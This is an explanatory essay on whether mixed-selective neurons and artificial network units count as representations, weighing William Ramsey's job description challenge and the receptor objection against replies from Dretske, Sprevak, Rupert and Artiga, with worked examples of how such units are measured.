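# The job description challenge and whether mixed-selective units are representations

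## What mixed-selective units are and what is being asked about them

A mixed-selective unit is a single neuron, or a single node in an artificial neural network, whose activity depends on two or more variables at once. A neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, for example, might fire strongly when a light on the left comes first in a trial but hardly at all when the same light comes second. Many such combinations match no feature of the world that anyone has a word for. Neuroscientists still commonly say that these neurons represent or encode the combinations, but philosophers of cognitive science disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. One of them, William Ramsey, posed the job description challenge, which requires a theory to show how a state functions as a representation and not only as a cause.

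"Unit" can refer to either a neuron or an artificial node. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) trace the term "mixed selectivity" to work on prefrontal cortex that Mattia Rigotti and colleagues published in 2013. Researchers who study artificial networks use a related term, "polysemantic", for units that respond to several apparently unrelated features.

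### Measuring what a unit responds to

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers vary the conditions an animal faces and record the neuron in each one. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) describe the usual steps. An electrode picks up voltage changes from nearby cells. Software filters the signal, detects the brief spikes and assigns each one to a putative single neuron by the shape of its waveform. Smoothing the spikes over time and averaging over repeated trials gives a firing rate for each condition. A regression then estimates how much that rate depends on each task variable.

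Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, give a simple task as an illustration. An animal hears a tone and must go left or right, and the pitch of the tone determines which choice is correct. In some blocks of trials correct choices to the right earn more, and in other blocks correct choices to the left do. Let x be 1 when the tone is high and 0 when it is low, and let y be 1 in a block that favours the right and 0 in a block that favours the left. There are four conditions, and the following equation captures any pattern of average responses to them:

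r = a + bx + cy + dxy

Here r is the unit's firing rate, and a is its rate when x and y are both 0. The coefficient b is the change in rate when only x goes to 1, and c is the change when only y does. The coefficient d is the interaction term, the part of the response to both together that the baseline and the two separate effects don't account for, so d = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0).

A unit has pure selectivity when d is zero and only one of b and c is not. It has linear mixed selectivity when b and c are both different from zero and d is zero, because the two effects then simply add. When d is not zero the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Four idealised units, with rates in arbitrary steps, show the difference:

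| Unit | Rule | x=0, y=0 | x=1, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=1 | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | r = x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | r = x + y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | r = xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | r = x + y − 2xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The AND unit is active for one combination and silent for the others. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* likens it to the "grandmother cell" of older neuroscience, which responds to a particular conjunction of features but to none of them individually. The XOR (short for "exclusive or") unit is active when exactly one of the two variables is 1. Its average rate is one half for either value of x and for either value of y, so an experimenter who examined one variable at a time would conclude that the unit responds to nothing in the task.

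A simple mechanism can produce an interaction. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, model a neuron as adding up its weighted inputs and passing the total through a nonlinear function, such as a threshold below which the neuron stays silent. Suppose a unit weights x and y equally and fires in proportion to how far their total exceeds its threshold. With the same inputs and weights, it is the sum unit if the threshold is 0 and the AND unit if the threshold is 1. The XOR unit needs one more stage, because no single threshold of this sort can produce it. One way to build it is to add x and y and subtract twice the output of an AND unit.

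Real firing rates are noisy, so a fitted d is never exactly zero, and researchers need a statistical test to decide whether it differs from zero by more than chance. Tye and colleagues recommend testing whether adding product terms such as xy helps the model predict firing rates in data not used to fit it.

The classification also depends on which variables the experimenter chose. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise. It is linearly mixed for those two variables but pure for the total amount of praise. Kaufman and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward, which someone could equally call purely selective for the value of an action. Similarly, if a high tone calls for a choice to the right in the task above, the XOR unit is active exactly when the correct choice is the poorly paid one. An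 experimenter who had started with "well paid" and "poorly paid" as the variable would have called the unit pure, although its responses would be the same. Vaccari and colleagues warn that "feature" and "variable" are vague terms, and that researchers may tend to call a unit pure when the parts of a complex variable seem to belong together (the two coordinates of a position, say) and mixed when they do not.

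### Readouts, population patterns and dimensionality

A readout is a later unit or process that takes a weighted sum of many units' activities and acts on the result. In the simplest case, it is a single neuron that fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Changing the weights changes the task the readout performs without changing the units that feed it.

The population pattern is the list of all the units' firing rates in one condition. It can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so three units give a three-dimensional space and a thousand units give a thousand-dimensional one. Four conditions give four points, however many units there are.

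Dimensionality is the number of independent directions that those points span. Tye and colleagues work through an example with three units. If all three are pure, the four points form a flat rectangle. Replacing one pure unit with a linear mixed unit tilts the rectangle without adding a dimension. Replacing it with a nonlinear mixed unit lifts one corner out of the plane, so the four points form a three-dimensional tetrahedron. A readout can then pick out the XOR conditions, which it could not do with any weighting of pure and linear mixed units.

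Kaufman and colleagues add two qualifications. Nonlinear mixing produces high dimensionality only if the units also differ from one another, since a thousand copies of one AND unit contribute no more dimensions than a single copy. Dimensionality is a property of the set of points, so unlike the label "pure" or "mixed", it does not depend on which variables the experimenter picked.

### How common such units are

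Estimates of how common mixed selectivity is vary considerably, partly because authors count different things. Tye and colleagues, who count linear and nonlinear mixing together, conclude that pure selectivity is "more of an exception than the rule", especially in the cortex. They place the pure units mainly where sensory signals enter the brain and where motor commands leave it. Vaccari and colleagues use "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear kind only and also regard it as widespread, with reports from sensory, prefrontal, parietal and motor areas in rodents, monkeys and, with some reservations, one human patient.

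*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), the largest survey so far, supports part of this picture. It analysed roughly 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while the animals turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen, and tested whether the neurons within a region fall into groups with similar response profiles. Only three regions had such groups, all primary sensory areas (one visual, one auditory and one for touch). In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the study's co-senior author Stefano Fusi described specialised neurons as exceptions. But a region can lack distinct groups even if every neuron in it mixes its variables linearly, so their absence does not show how many units have an interaction term. Another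 of the study's findings is better evidence of interaction terms. In every region, a linear readout could make over 90 per cent of the possible two-way divisions of the conditions, which would not be possible with only pure and linear mixed units.

Researchers who count nonlinear units one by one can find small numbers of them. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded from two areas of the cortex in two macaques. A square appeared on a screen, and a second square appeared after a three-second delay. The monkey had to keep its gaze still if the locations matched and look at the second square if they differed. The two variables were a square's location and whether it came first or second. A neuron counted as nonlinearly mixed if its preference among locations changed significantly with the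 order.

| Comparison | Prefrontal | Parietal |
|---|---|---|
| Location × first or second square | 8.7% (35 of 404) | 4.4% (29 of 654) |
| Location × first square or delay | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Location × reward | near chance | near chance |

The prefrontal neurons were more selective in general, which could have inflated the gap in the first row. When Dang and colleagues matched the samples for overall selectivity, the gap shrank but did not disappear (8.6 against 6.6 per cent in one version of the comparison). They tested at the 5 per cent level, which would pick out about one neuron in twenty even if no neuron had a real interaction. The parietal figure of 4.4 per cent is therefore no higher than chance would produce. The prefrontal figure is clearly higher, though a fair share of those 35 neurons are probably false positives too. The interaction did not weaken on trials where the monkeys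 made mistakes, although one might expect it to if they relied on it to do the task. Dang and colleagues note that there were few such neurons, and fewer error trials than correct ones, so they could have missed a real drop.

Measurement errors can push the estimates in either direction. If an animal tends to run fast in one part of its enclosure, a neuron that responds only to speed will also seem to respond to place. *INTENSE (2026)*, a study of behavioural selectivity in calcium recordings, attributes about 40 per cent of the apparent mixed selectivity in its hippocampal data to such correlations. Vaccari and colleagues point out that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested with enough variables. It seems safe to say that mixed selectivity in the broad sense is common outside the primary sensory areas. How many units have a substantial interaction term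 is much less certain, and appears to vary with the area, the task and the pair of variables. The philosophical question arises for any unit whose activity correlates with an arbitrary combination of variables, however common such units are.

### Two questions about representation

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, such as the ink on a map, and the content is what it represents, such as the course of a river. In a brain or an artificial network, the vehicle might be one unit's activity or the pattern of activity across a whole population of units, and an argument about one may not hold for the other.

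What something represents is also a separate question from whether it is a representation at all. Suppose someone finds a row of notches on an old doorpost. They might record the heights of a growing child or the number of sacks that went through the door, and choosing between these is the content question. But if a chain wore the notches into the wood over the years, they record nothing, even though a careful observer could still learn from them how often the chain moved. Whether the notches are a record at all is the status question. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that both philosophers and cognitive scientists have tended to conflate the two questions or neglect the second, and that some theories that seem to be rivals are answers to different questions.

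Both questions apply to the AND unit in the tone task. If the unit represents something, its content might be "high tone in a block that favours the right" or "the better-paid choice is available, and it is on the right". These contents differ, but in this task they are true on the same trials. The status question, which comes before the choice between them, is whether the unit's activity stands for any state of affairs or only rises under certain conditions and affects whatever lies downstream.

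The scientific literature usually goes further than this. Dang and colleagues introduce nonlinear mixed selectivity as the "conjunctive representations of multiple tasks" in the activity of single neurons, which makes a significant interaction term a representation by definition. Vaccari and colleagues describe a neural representation as a direct correlation between measurable features of the environment and the activity of neurons. "Encode" has a precise sense that is even weaker. Bayones and colleagues give the standard measure, mutual information, which expresses in bits how strongly a response and a task variable depend on each other. If the four conditions are equally likely, the XOR unit carries zero bits of information about x, zero about y, and one bit about whether x and y differ.

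Nobody disputes such figures when the measurements are sound. They describe how the unit's activity varies with the conditions, which the equation with its coefficient d already described. The dispute is over whether saying that the unit represents the combination adds anything to saying that it responds to the combination.

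## The job description challenge and the case against receptors

Ramsey set out the challenge in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He worried that cognitive scientists had come to apply the word "representation" to almost any inner state that helps to cause behaviour. Suppose someone explains a mental ability in purely mechanical terms, with inner states that respond to particular inputs and produce particular outputs. Many researchers would say that those states represent the inputs, and that the mechanism as a whole represents the system's know-how. Ramsey objected that this usage makes a theory of the mind without representations almost inconceivable, even though whether minds work by representing things should be an open empirical question.

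He calls one large family of these states receptors. His case against them runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory that explains behaviour by inner representations must describe, in physical or computational terms, a job that a state does as a representation. The state's having content must matter to how it does that job.
2. The job must be recognisably like the one that familiar representations, such as maps, do for the people who use them.
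3. A receptor's job is to respond reliably to some condition and pass an effect along.
4. Many things that nobody takes to represent anything do this same job, and calling them causal mediators leaves nothing about their work unexplained.
5. So being a receptor does not make a state a representation.

The conclusion does not rule out that some receptors are representations because of something else they do. Most replies to Ramsey try to say what that is.

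### What the challenge demands

Ramsey illustrates the first premise with a biologist who claims that some organ contains a pump and, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so this account, even if it is a good account of the organ, describes a sponge rather than a pump. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives a similar example. If a physiologist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then explained the filtering by describing nephrons and hormones, a listener could accept the whole explanation and still ask where the representations came in.

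Explaining what gives a state its content does not explain what makes it function as a representation. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it functions as a representation because a walker uses it to find out which way to go.

The second premise uses maps and other familiar examples because Ramsey does not think anyone can define representation. He takes the ordinary concept to be a loose cluster, like the concept of a game, and expects any tidy definition to let in things that do not belong. He criticises a definition by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that says X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that what his digestion does with a cold beer depends on what else he has eaten, so the beer would designate his earlier meal. He proposes instead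 to examine how a supposed representation works and then ask whether people would recognise its role as representing. He accepts that this requires judgement and that the boundary will be vague.

People read maps, compass needles and words, but the brain has no small person inside it to read its states. A good job description therefore has to show how a state could function as a map, for example, in a mechanism that has no reader. Ramsey thinks this is possible for maps. A system can work through an inner model of its surroundings before it acts, and the explanation of its success will mention that parts of the model stand for parts of the surroundings. He doubts that anyone can show this for states that merely depend on what they indicate.

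Ramsey gives two reasons why a science should care about the ordinary concept of representation, even though physicists and biologists redefine words freely. He first imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria. The theory would explain a great deal, but none of its explanations would depend on anything representing anything. He adds that researchers who call states representations usually assume that they can explain some mistakes in behaviour by false representations, and they are not entitled to that explanation if the states cannot be false.

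The book examines four notions of representation in this way. Grush (2008), in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, goes through them chapter by chapter:

| Notion | What it covers | Ramsey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Symbols that one part of a computing system passes to another as values to work on | Genuine |
| Structural | An inner model that a system uses in place of the thing modelled | Genuine |
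| Receptor | A state that responds reliably to some condition | Not genuine |
| Tacit | Know-how spread through a system's dispositions, with no separate vehicle | Not genuine |

Ramsey finds the genuine kinds of representation mostly in classical theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and the other kinds mostly in neuroscience and in work on artificial neural networks. He suggests that the newer fields kept the word "representation" out of habit, much as Copernicus kept the solid spheres that carried the stars in Ptolemy's astronomy, though his own system no longer needed them. Grush replies that kinds of representation do not correspond to styles of modelling. For example, researchers on motor control say that the brain has models that predict the results of movements, and these models would pass Ramsey's own test. This is a good objection to Ramsey's history and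 to any conclusion that brains contain no representations. It does not affect the five steps above, which concern only what follows from the fact that a state is a receptor.

### Firing pins, rust and edge detectors

Neuroscientists often call receptors "detectors", as Ramsey notes in the summary of *The receptor notion and its problems*, the fourth chapter of his book. The idea is that a state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, lists the cases of representation that Ramsey thinks people justify this way. They include cells in the primary visual cortex that fire for edges, cells in a frog's brain that fire for flies, and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect.

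Fire regularly causes smoke, and water and oxygen regularly cause iron to rust. A person can infer from a rusty gate that the air has been damp, yet few people would say that the rust represents damp air. Ramsey's best-known example is the firing pin of a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge and the gun goes off. The pin's movement depends on the trigger about as reliably as any neuron's firing depends on its preferred stimulus, and it has a definite effect. Saying that the movement represents the pulling of the trigger would add nothing to an account of how the gun works, because that account is already complete once it mentions that the pin connects the trigger to the cartridge.

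These examples support two separate complaints. The first is that the receptor notion makes almost everything a representation, which Ramsey calls pan-representationalism. Immune cells respond selectively to infections and set off further responses, so they would represent diseases. Ramsey raises a similar worry about the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains content by biological function and allows that a rush of adrenaline represents the kind of situation that calls for strenuous activity. Morgan cites other critics of Millikan who argue that, on her view, saliva would represent food and some interactions between trees would have content.

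Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many detectors in animals, plants and bacteria are full representations, not borderline ones. Someone who holds this view can accept many of the supposed absurdities. But finding representations in a brain would then no longer show that the brain differs in any important way from a flytrap.

The other complaint is that calling a receptor a representation explains nothing further. This would be a problem even if receptors were rare, and using "representation" more broadly doesn't solve it. Fred Dretske's theory comes closer to answering this complaint than the first.

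### Dretske's recruitment account

The philosopher Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of a state could affect what an organism does. The difficulty is that brain states might affect behavior only through their physical properties. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in the shattering. Rupert's *Representation and mental representation* (2018) gives a detailed account of the solution in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

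It begins with indication, which Dretske defines by probability. Let v be the activity of some inner unit. What v indicates is the smallest set of conditions, i, for which

P(i | v) = 1

In words, whenever the unit is active, it is certain that at least one of the conditions in i holds. If both cows and horses activate the unit, its activity indicates "cow or horse". Indication in this sense can never be mistaken, because anything that activates the unit belongs to i by definition. Dretske believes that whatever can represent can also misrepresent, so he agrees with Ramsey that indicating something is not enough to represent it.

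The other requirement is learning. Suppose that when the unit is active, its owner sometimes crosses the barn to fetch a milking stool. If there is a cow in the barn, the trip is rewarded, which strengthens the connection between the unit and the fetching. If there is a horse, the connection is not strengthened. After enough trips, the unit reliably causes its owner to fetch the stool. Horses still set it off, so P(cow | v) is less than 1, but the unit has acquired the function of indicating cows. If a horse later sets it off, the unit misrepresents the horse as a cow.

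Dretske explains what difference the content makes by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, since it explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than turning on a light. In the barn, the unit's physical activity triggers the movement, and the fact that the unit indicated cows explains why that activity leads to the stool rather than to a saddle. Content therefore helps explain behaviour, although it does not trigger it. An indicator becomes a representation when learning recruits it to cause some behaviour because of what it indicates.

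Ramsey says in *Demands on a representational theory* that Dretske asks exactly the right questions, but he rejects Dretske's answer because he thinks it reduces representation to something else. Rust and smoke are no longer counterexamples, since nobody recruited them to do anything, but the firing pin still is. Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered* that gunmakers build the pin into the gun because it reliably links the trigger to the discharge. This link is thus a structuring cause of the pin's place in the mechanism, yet the pin still represents nothing. Ramsey makes the same point about spark plugs.

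Rupert and *Representation Re-construed* both discuss the step where Ramsey thinks Dretske's theory goes wrong. Dretske infers that if a system recruited a state because it carries information about something, then carrying that information is the state's function. Ramsey denies that this follows. A man who plants a tree to shade his yard relies on a dependable connection between trees and shade, but the tree does not inform him of anything. Similarly, learning could connect the unit to the fetching of stools because the unit tends to be active when cows are about, and the unit might still be only a causal mediator, a dependable link between cows and the fetching of stools.

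Dretske's account of error has a related problem. A firing pin that sticks has failed to do its job, but it has not misrepresented anything. The unit also fails when the horse activates it, but we can call that failure a misrepresentation only if we already accept that the unit's job is to represent cows, which is the point in dispute.

Dretske also requires the organism itself to have learned the connection. Guns do not learn, so the firing pin does not test this part of his theory, and Rupert complains that Ramsey gives it too little weight. The requirement has the drawback of excluding innate detectors. As Artiga explains, Dretske held that natural selection can explain why a trait is common in a population but not why a particular animal has it. Artiga thinks most philosophers now reject that view, and he wants to count innate detectors as representations too. Anyone who agrees with him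 needs another reason to exclude the firing pin.

Even with the learning requirement in place, Ramsey's objection seems to me only partly answered.

Learning explains how the unit came to have its job but does not obviously change what the job is. A mediator that an animal acquires by learning may work in the same way as one that an engineer installs.

### Hidden units in artificial networks

Ramsey had made a related case ten years earlier about connectionist networks, which consist of simple artificial units joined by adjustable connections. *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) examined the connection weights and the hidden units, the units between a network's input and output. Researchers commonly described both as representations. Ramsey argued that their usual reasons for doing so did not yield a notion of representation that explained anything, and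 that connectionist theories would lose nothing by dropping that notion.

Suppose a network learns to pronounce written words, and one of its hidden units comes to respond mainly to vowels. To explain why the network produces a certain sound, one needs the input, the weights and the rule by which each unit turns its inputs into activity, which together determine the output completely. Saying that the unit represents vowels may help a person follow the calculation, but no step of the calculation depends on that description.

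An opponent could reply that the unit helps explain the network's behavior, since removing it would change the output. Ramsey later conceded that he had asked the wrong question in his 1997 article. He had asked only whether the notion of representation was useful in explanations, and had set aside whether the states really were representations. By 2007 he thought the two questions could not be separated, because what matters is whether a state's role in the explanation is that of a representation. A hidden unit may be indispensable to the network, as a firing pin is to a gun, without serving as a representation.

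Some of Ramsey's critics answer that the pattern of activity across all the hidden units mirrors the relations among the categories the network has learned. Morgan reports that this is the standard view among connectionists. But it is a claim about structural representation in a population of units, and it would not show that any single hidden unit represents the condition that activates it.

Ramsey claims only that if connectionist models of the kind he discusses are correct, minds contain no representations of the sort that everyday psychology assumes. He explained this in a comment on *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a critical blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, and added that he does not endorse connectionism or any other theory of how the mind is built. He also said he was trying to defend the idea of mental representation against a "creeping deflationism" that would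 find it in virtually every system.

### Three ways to give receptors a larger role

Sprevak accepts that a state can meet Dretske's conditions without being a representation, but he objects that Ramsey treats the receptor notion as a complete theory when it could be one part of a theory. A state might count as a representation because of its wider role in explaining why the organism succeeds, while reliable covariation determines what it represents. Neuroscientists usually treat edge-detecting cells as contributing to an inner model of the scene, and the organism succeeds partly because activity in those cells is a good substitute for edges in the world. If that sort of explanation justifies calling the parts of a classical model representations, Sprevak sees no reason why it should not justify calling edge detectors representations too. Piccinini goes further and suspects that even models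 and maps need something like Dretske's account.

Sprevak's proposal fits well with Ramsey's distinction between having content and functioning as a representation. It is probably the most promising of the replies, but it changes what a defender of receptors has to show. Evidence that a cell fires for edges would support a claim about its content, if it has any. Showing that the cell functions as a representation would require separate evidence that later processes use its activity as a substitute for edges, and a recording of the cell's responses cannot provide that.

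Rupert disputes the charge that receptors are too common. Electrostatic forces help copy DNA into RNA and also act everywhere else in the universe, yet nobody concludes that molecular biologists should give up their concepts. A respectable scientific kind can therefore consist of ingredients found throughout nature, provided that they combine in a distinctive way. Ramsey told Rupert in personal correspondence that his worry was slightly different. He is troubled that the ingredients seem to play the same role in the brain as they do elsewhere, namely causal mediation.

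In response, Rupert lists three conditions that a detector must meet to be a mental representation:

- It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide behaviour towards the very things that the best theory of content says it represents.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, in which a network adjusts its connections to reduce its errors.

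His example is a unit whose activity correlates with the presence of an acquaintance called John and that helps produce behaviour directed at John, such as saying "Hi, John". One day the subject says "Hi, John" to Tom, a stranger. A modeller could say that the unit had represented "John or Tom" all along. Rupert compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the data already collected but predicts new data badly. It is better to say that the unit represents John and misrepresented Tom.

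Rupert also denies that detectors are as limited as firing pins. An edge detector contributes to seeing a table, and someone who sees a table may put a cup on it or push it against a door. This is a real difference, since a firing pin has only one use. But a car battery powers the starter, the headlamps and the radio without representing anything to them, so having many uses is not enough to make something a representation.

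The conditions do separate detectors in minds from the parts of guns. It is less clear whether they answer Ramsey, because two of them concern the system around the state and the process that gave the state its role. The condition about guiding behaviour comes closest to describing a representational job, but a learned causal link between John's face and the greeting seems to satisfy it. The mistake about Tom also has a simple causal explanation, since Tom looks enough like John to trigger the same link.

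This would not much trouble Rupert. He says he is describing mental representation as a scientific kind and takes no position on what representation is in general. He thinks that scientific terms keep only a loose connection to their everyday meanings, and that Ramsey holds cognitive science to too definite a description. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how far a scientific use of "representation" can differ from the ordinary one before it becomes a different concept.

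*Representation Re-construed* notes that scientists do not, in practice, say that firing pins represent. According to its Organism-Receptor account, scientists apply the receptor notion only to things they see as organisms. To see something as an organism is to attribute goals and behaviour to it, and to believe that the behaviour serves the goals and that internal mechanisms produce the behaviour. A state then represents a condition if the condition reliably causes the state and the state has a function in one of those mechanisms.

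Frogs fit this description easily. The frog's goals also help to determine content, because flies are food and the small pellets that can fool its visual system are not. The account is less clear about Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s collecting drink cans. People who are comfortable attributing goals to Herbert will also be comfortable attributing representations to it. Hardly anyone thinks a gun has goals, so on this account its firing pin is not a representation.

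This may well be an accurate description of how scientists talk. As the article acknowledges, though, it is limited as an answer to Ramsey because it gives conditions for ascribing representations and does not say what makes a state a representation. It also counts causal relays as representations if they are part of the system that produces an organism's behaviour. Adrenaline would probably qualify, because threats reliably cause its release and it helps an animal to flee. The pin and the frog's cell would then differ in the kind of thing that contains them, but they might still do the same job.

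### A unit tuned to one clear feature

Artiga's main example, a cricket's escape from bats, involves about as simple a role as a real neuron can have. Bats hunt crickets at night by sending out ultrasound and listening for the echo. The field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* has 60 to 70 auditory receptor cells connected to the eardrums on its front legs, and about a quarter of them respond best to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These excite a neuron, AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away.

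AN2 responds to ultrasound, its activity makes the cricket turn, and natural selection presumably connected the two because ultrasound often came from a bat. An observer who knows these facts can predict what the cricket will do and explain why the behaviour is useful. Ramsey's argument is compatible with all of this, but the further claim that activity in AN2 represents a bat still needs support. Artiga offers three reasons for it: attributing content to detectors helps to explain behaviour, guides research and allows for misrepresentation.

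If an experimenter makes the cricket swerve by playing ultrasound through a loudspeaker, Artiga can say that AN2 has misrepresented the loudspeaker as a bat. Ramsey can say that an unusual cause has set off a mechanism that bats normally set off. Both descriptions predict the same swerve. Evidence that AN2's activity has a role that a relay does not have would favour Artiga's description. For example, the cricket might use the activity to keep track of where the bat is after the sound has stopped, or combine it with other information in a model of its surroundings. An edge detector in the visual cortex is a better candidate for a representation than AN2 because there is more reason to think that later stages of vision use its activity in ways like these.

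None of this depends on how simple the feature is. "Ultrasound" and "vertical edge" are convenient labels for the conditions that activate these cells, but none of Ramsey's premises concerns whether a condition has a label, and on neither Dretske's account nor Sprevak's does having one help make a state a representation. Even a neuron with pure selectivity for a single, easily named variable can count as a representation only because of what the rest of the system does with its activity.

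## Applying the objection to units that respond to arbitrary conjunctions

Ramsey's argument applies without change to a unit that responds to a conjunction, but the evidence that such a unit is a representation is different. A researcher who studies an edge detector, or the cricket's AN2 neuron, can name a condition in advance and show that the neuron tracks it better than it tracks the alternatives. This is at least a first reason to think the neuron represents the condition. With a mixed unit, researchers often find the condition by looking at what the unit responds to, a method that always yields some condition.

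### Measuring what a mixed unit tracks

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the findings that neuroscientists cite when they claim that a neural response r represents a feature s. They distinguish four dimensions, three of which are statistical:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

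H(s) is the entropy of s, the uncertainty in bits about its value (one bit for a fair coin). I(s;r) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing r reduces that uncertainty. The letter n stands for any other feature in the analysis, and the vertical bar means "given".

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, and specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. Invariance is below 1 if the response still varies with n when s stays the same. In Pohl and colleagues' example, a response that differs between ripe and unripe apples is sensitive to ripeness. It is also invariant to colour if ripe apples produce the same response whether they are red or green. The fourth dimension, functionality, is causal and requires the brain to use the information that r carries about s.

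Suppose that the feature of interest, x, and the other feature, y, are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the units have no noise. The AND unit is active in one of the four conditions, so H(r) = 0.81 bits. It is always silent when x is 0 and active half the time when x is 1, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(r|x), is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. Dividing by H(x), which is 1, gives a sensitivity of 0.31, and dividing by H(r) gives a specificity of 0.38. All the variation that remains once x is fixed comes from y, so the invariance is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.

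| Unit | H(r) in bits | Sensitivity to x | Specificity to x | Invariance to y | Sensitivity to the pair (x, y) | Specificity to the pair (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (r = x) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The pure unit's invariance is undefined because its response does not vary once x is fixed, so the formula divides zero by zero. Adding a little noise that does not depend on y would make its invariance 1.

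The XOR unit scores zero on all three measures for x and, by symmetry, for y. Pohl and colleagues also define conditional versions of sensitivity and specificity, which they recommend where features interact. The XOR unit's sensitivity to x given y is 1, because x can be determined exactly from y and the unit's response. Pohl and colleagues say that a response with mixed selectivity is "specific only to the combination" of the features, which is consistent with the last column of the table.

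### Why some combination always fits

The figures in that column would be 1 for any other noiseless unit too. If x and y together determine the response r, then knowing both leaves no uncertainty about r, so I((x,y);r) equals H(r).

An analyst can also raise the sensitivity to 1 by grouping the conditions by the response they produce. Let s be the statement "one of the conditions that activate this unit holds". If the unit is always either active or silent, s and r are the same variable. A unit whose responses to the four conditions were set by four coin tosses would pass this test perfectly, unless all four tosses came out the same.

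A unit with two levels of activity could respond to four conditions in 16 ways, and in 14 of them the response varies. Only two of these 14 patterns track x alone (r = x and its opposite), so someone who correctly predicts that a unit will track x has learned something about it. Predicting that the unit will track some combination or other is uninformative, because all 14 patterns do. A conjunction that the researcher names in advance, such as whether x and y differ, is as informative as x, because only two of the 14 patterns track it. The problem therefore comes from choosing the conjunction after seeing the responses.

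Noise lowers the scores but does not change the ranking. Any feature defined by grouping the four conditions carries at most as much information about the response as the full combination does, so no such feature can have a higher specificity, whatever the unit is like. Indication in Dretske's sense has a similar guarantee, since it can never be mistaken.

Pohl and colleagues warn that the results depend on which features an analyst includes. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Their remedy is to vary the two independently. This helps to identify what a response tracks, but it helps less with the status question of whether the response is a representation at all, as one of their examples shows. Activity in parts of the parietal cortex varies with the number of items on a screen, but in some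 studies it also varied with the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the region may represent a mixture of number and size. When the activity fails the test of invariance, they assign it a different content and do not consider that it might have no content at all. As long as a response varies with the conditions, some feature will always score best on the statistical measures.

Only functionality could rule out a response altogether, and it does not rule out the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement is highly sensitive and specific to the trigger, and interfering with the pin changes whether the gun fires. Pohl and colleagues would not regard this as an objection, because they say they did not design the framework to settle what a representation is.

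Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report two responses to an earlier version of the framework. John Krakauer and Ramsey argue that it overstates what neural representations explain, since explanations in terms of causal mediators would work as well. They want a higher standard of evidence, such as one based on how higher-level computations consume a state. Kenneth Aizawa replies that the case for neural representations need not rest on covariation, because neuroscientists, like scientists in many other fields, can posit unseen states that best explain what they observe. This may be a good defence of representations in general, but it gives little reason to count a mixed unit as a representation if the unit was found by recording its activity, not posited to explain behaviour.

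### Where the objection is stronger and where it is weaker

A task with three yes-or-no variables has eight conditions. Suppose a unit is active in three of them, which have nothing in common except that they activate the unit. Later, the unit also becomes active in a fourth. A defender of representation would like to call this an error, but someone could equally say that what the unit represents had included all four conditions from the start.

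Most accounts require that a representation be able to misrepresent, and it is hard to say what misrepresenting would be for a unit that responds to an arbitrary conjunction. Rupert could dismiss "John or Tom" as overfitting, but that would not be a reason to prefer a list of three unrelated conditions to a list of four. The defender could point out that the unit is usually silent in the fourth condition, but a sticking firing pin also departs from its usual response without misrepresenting anything.

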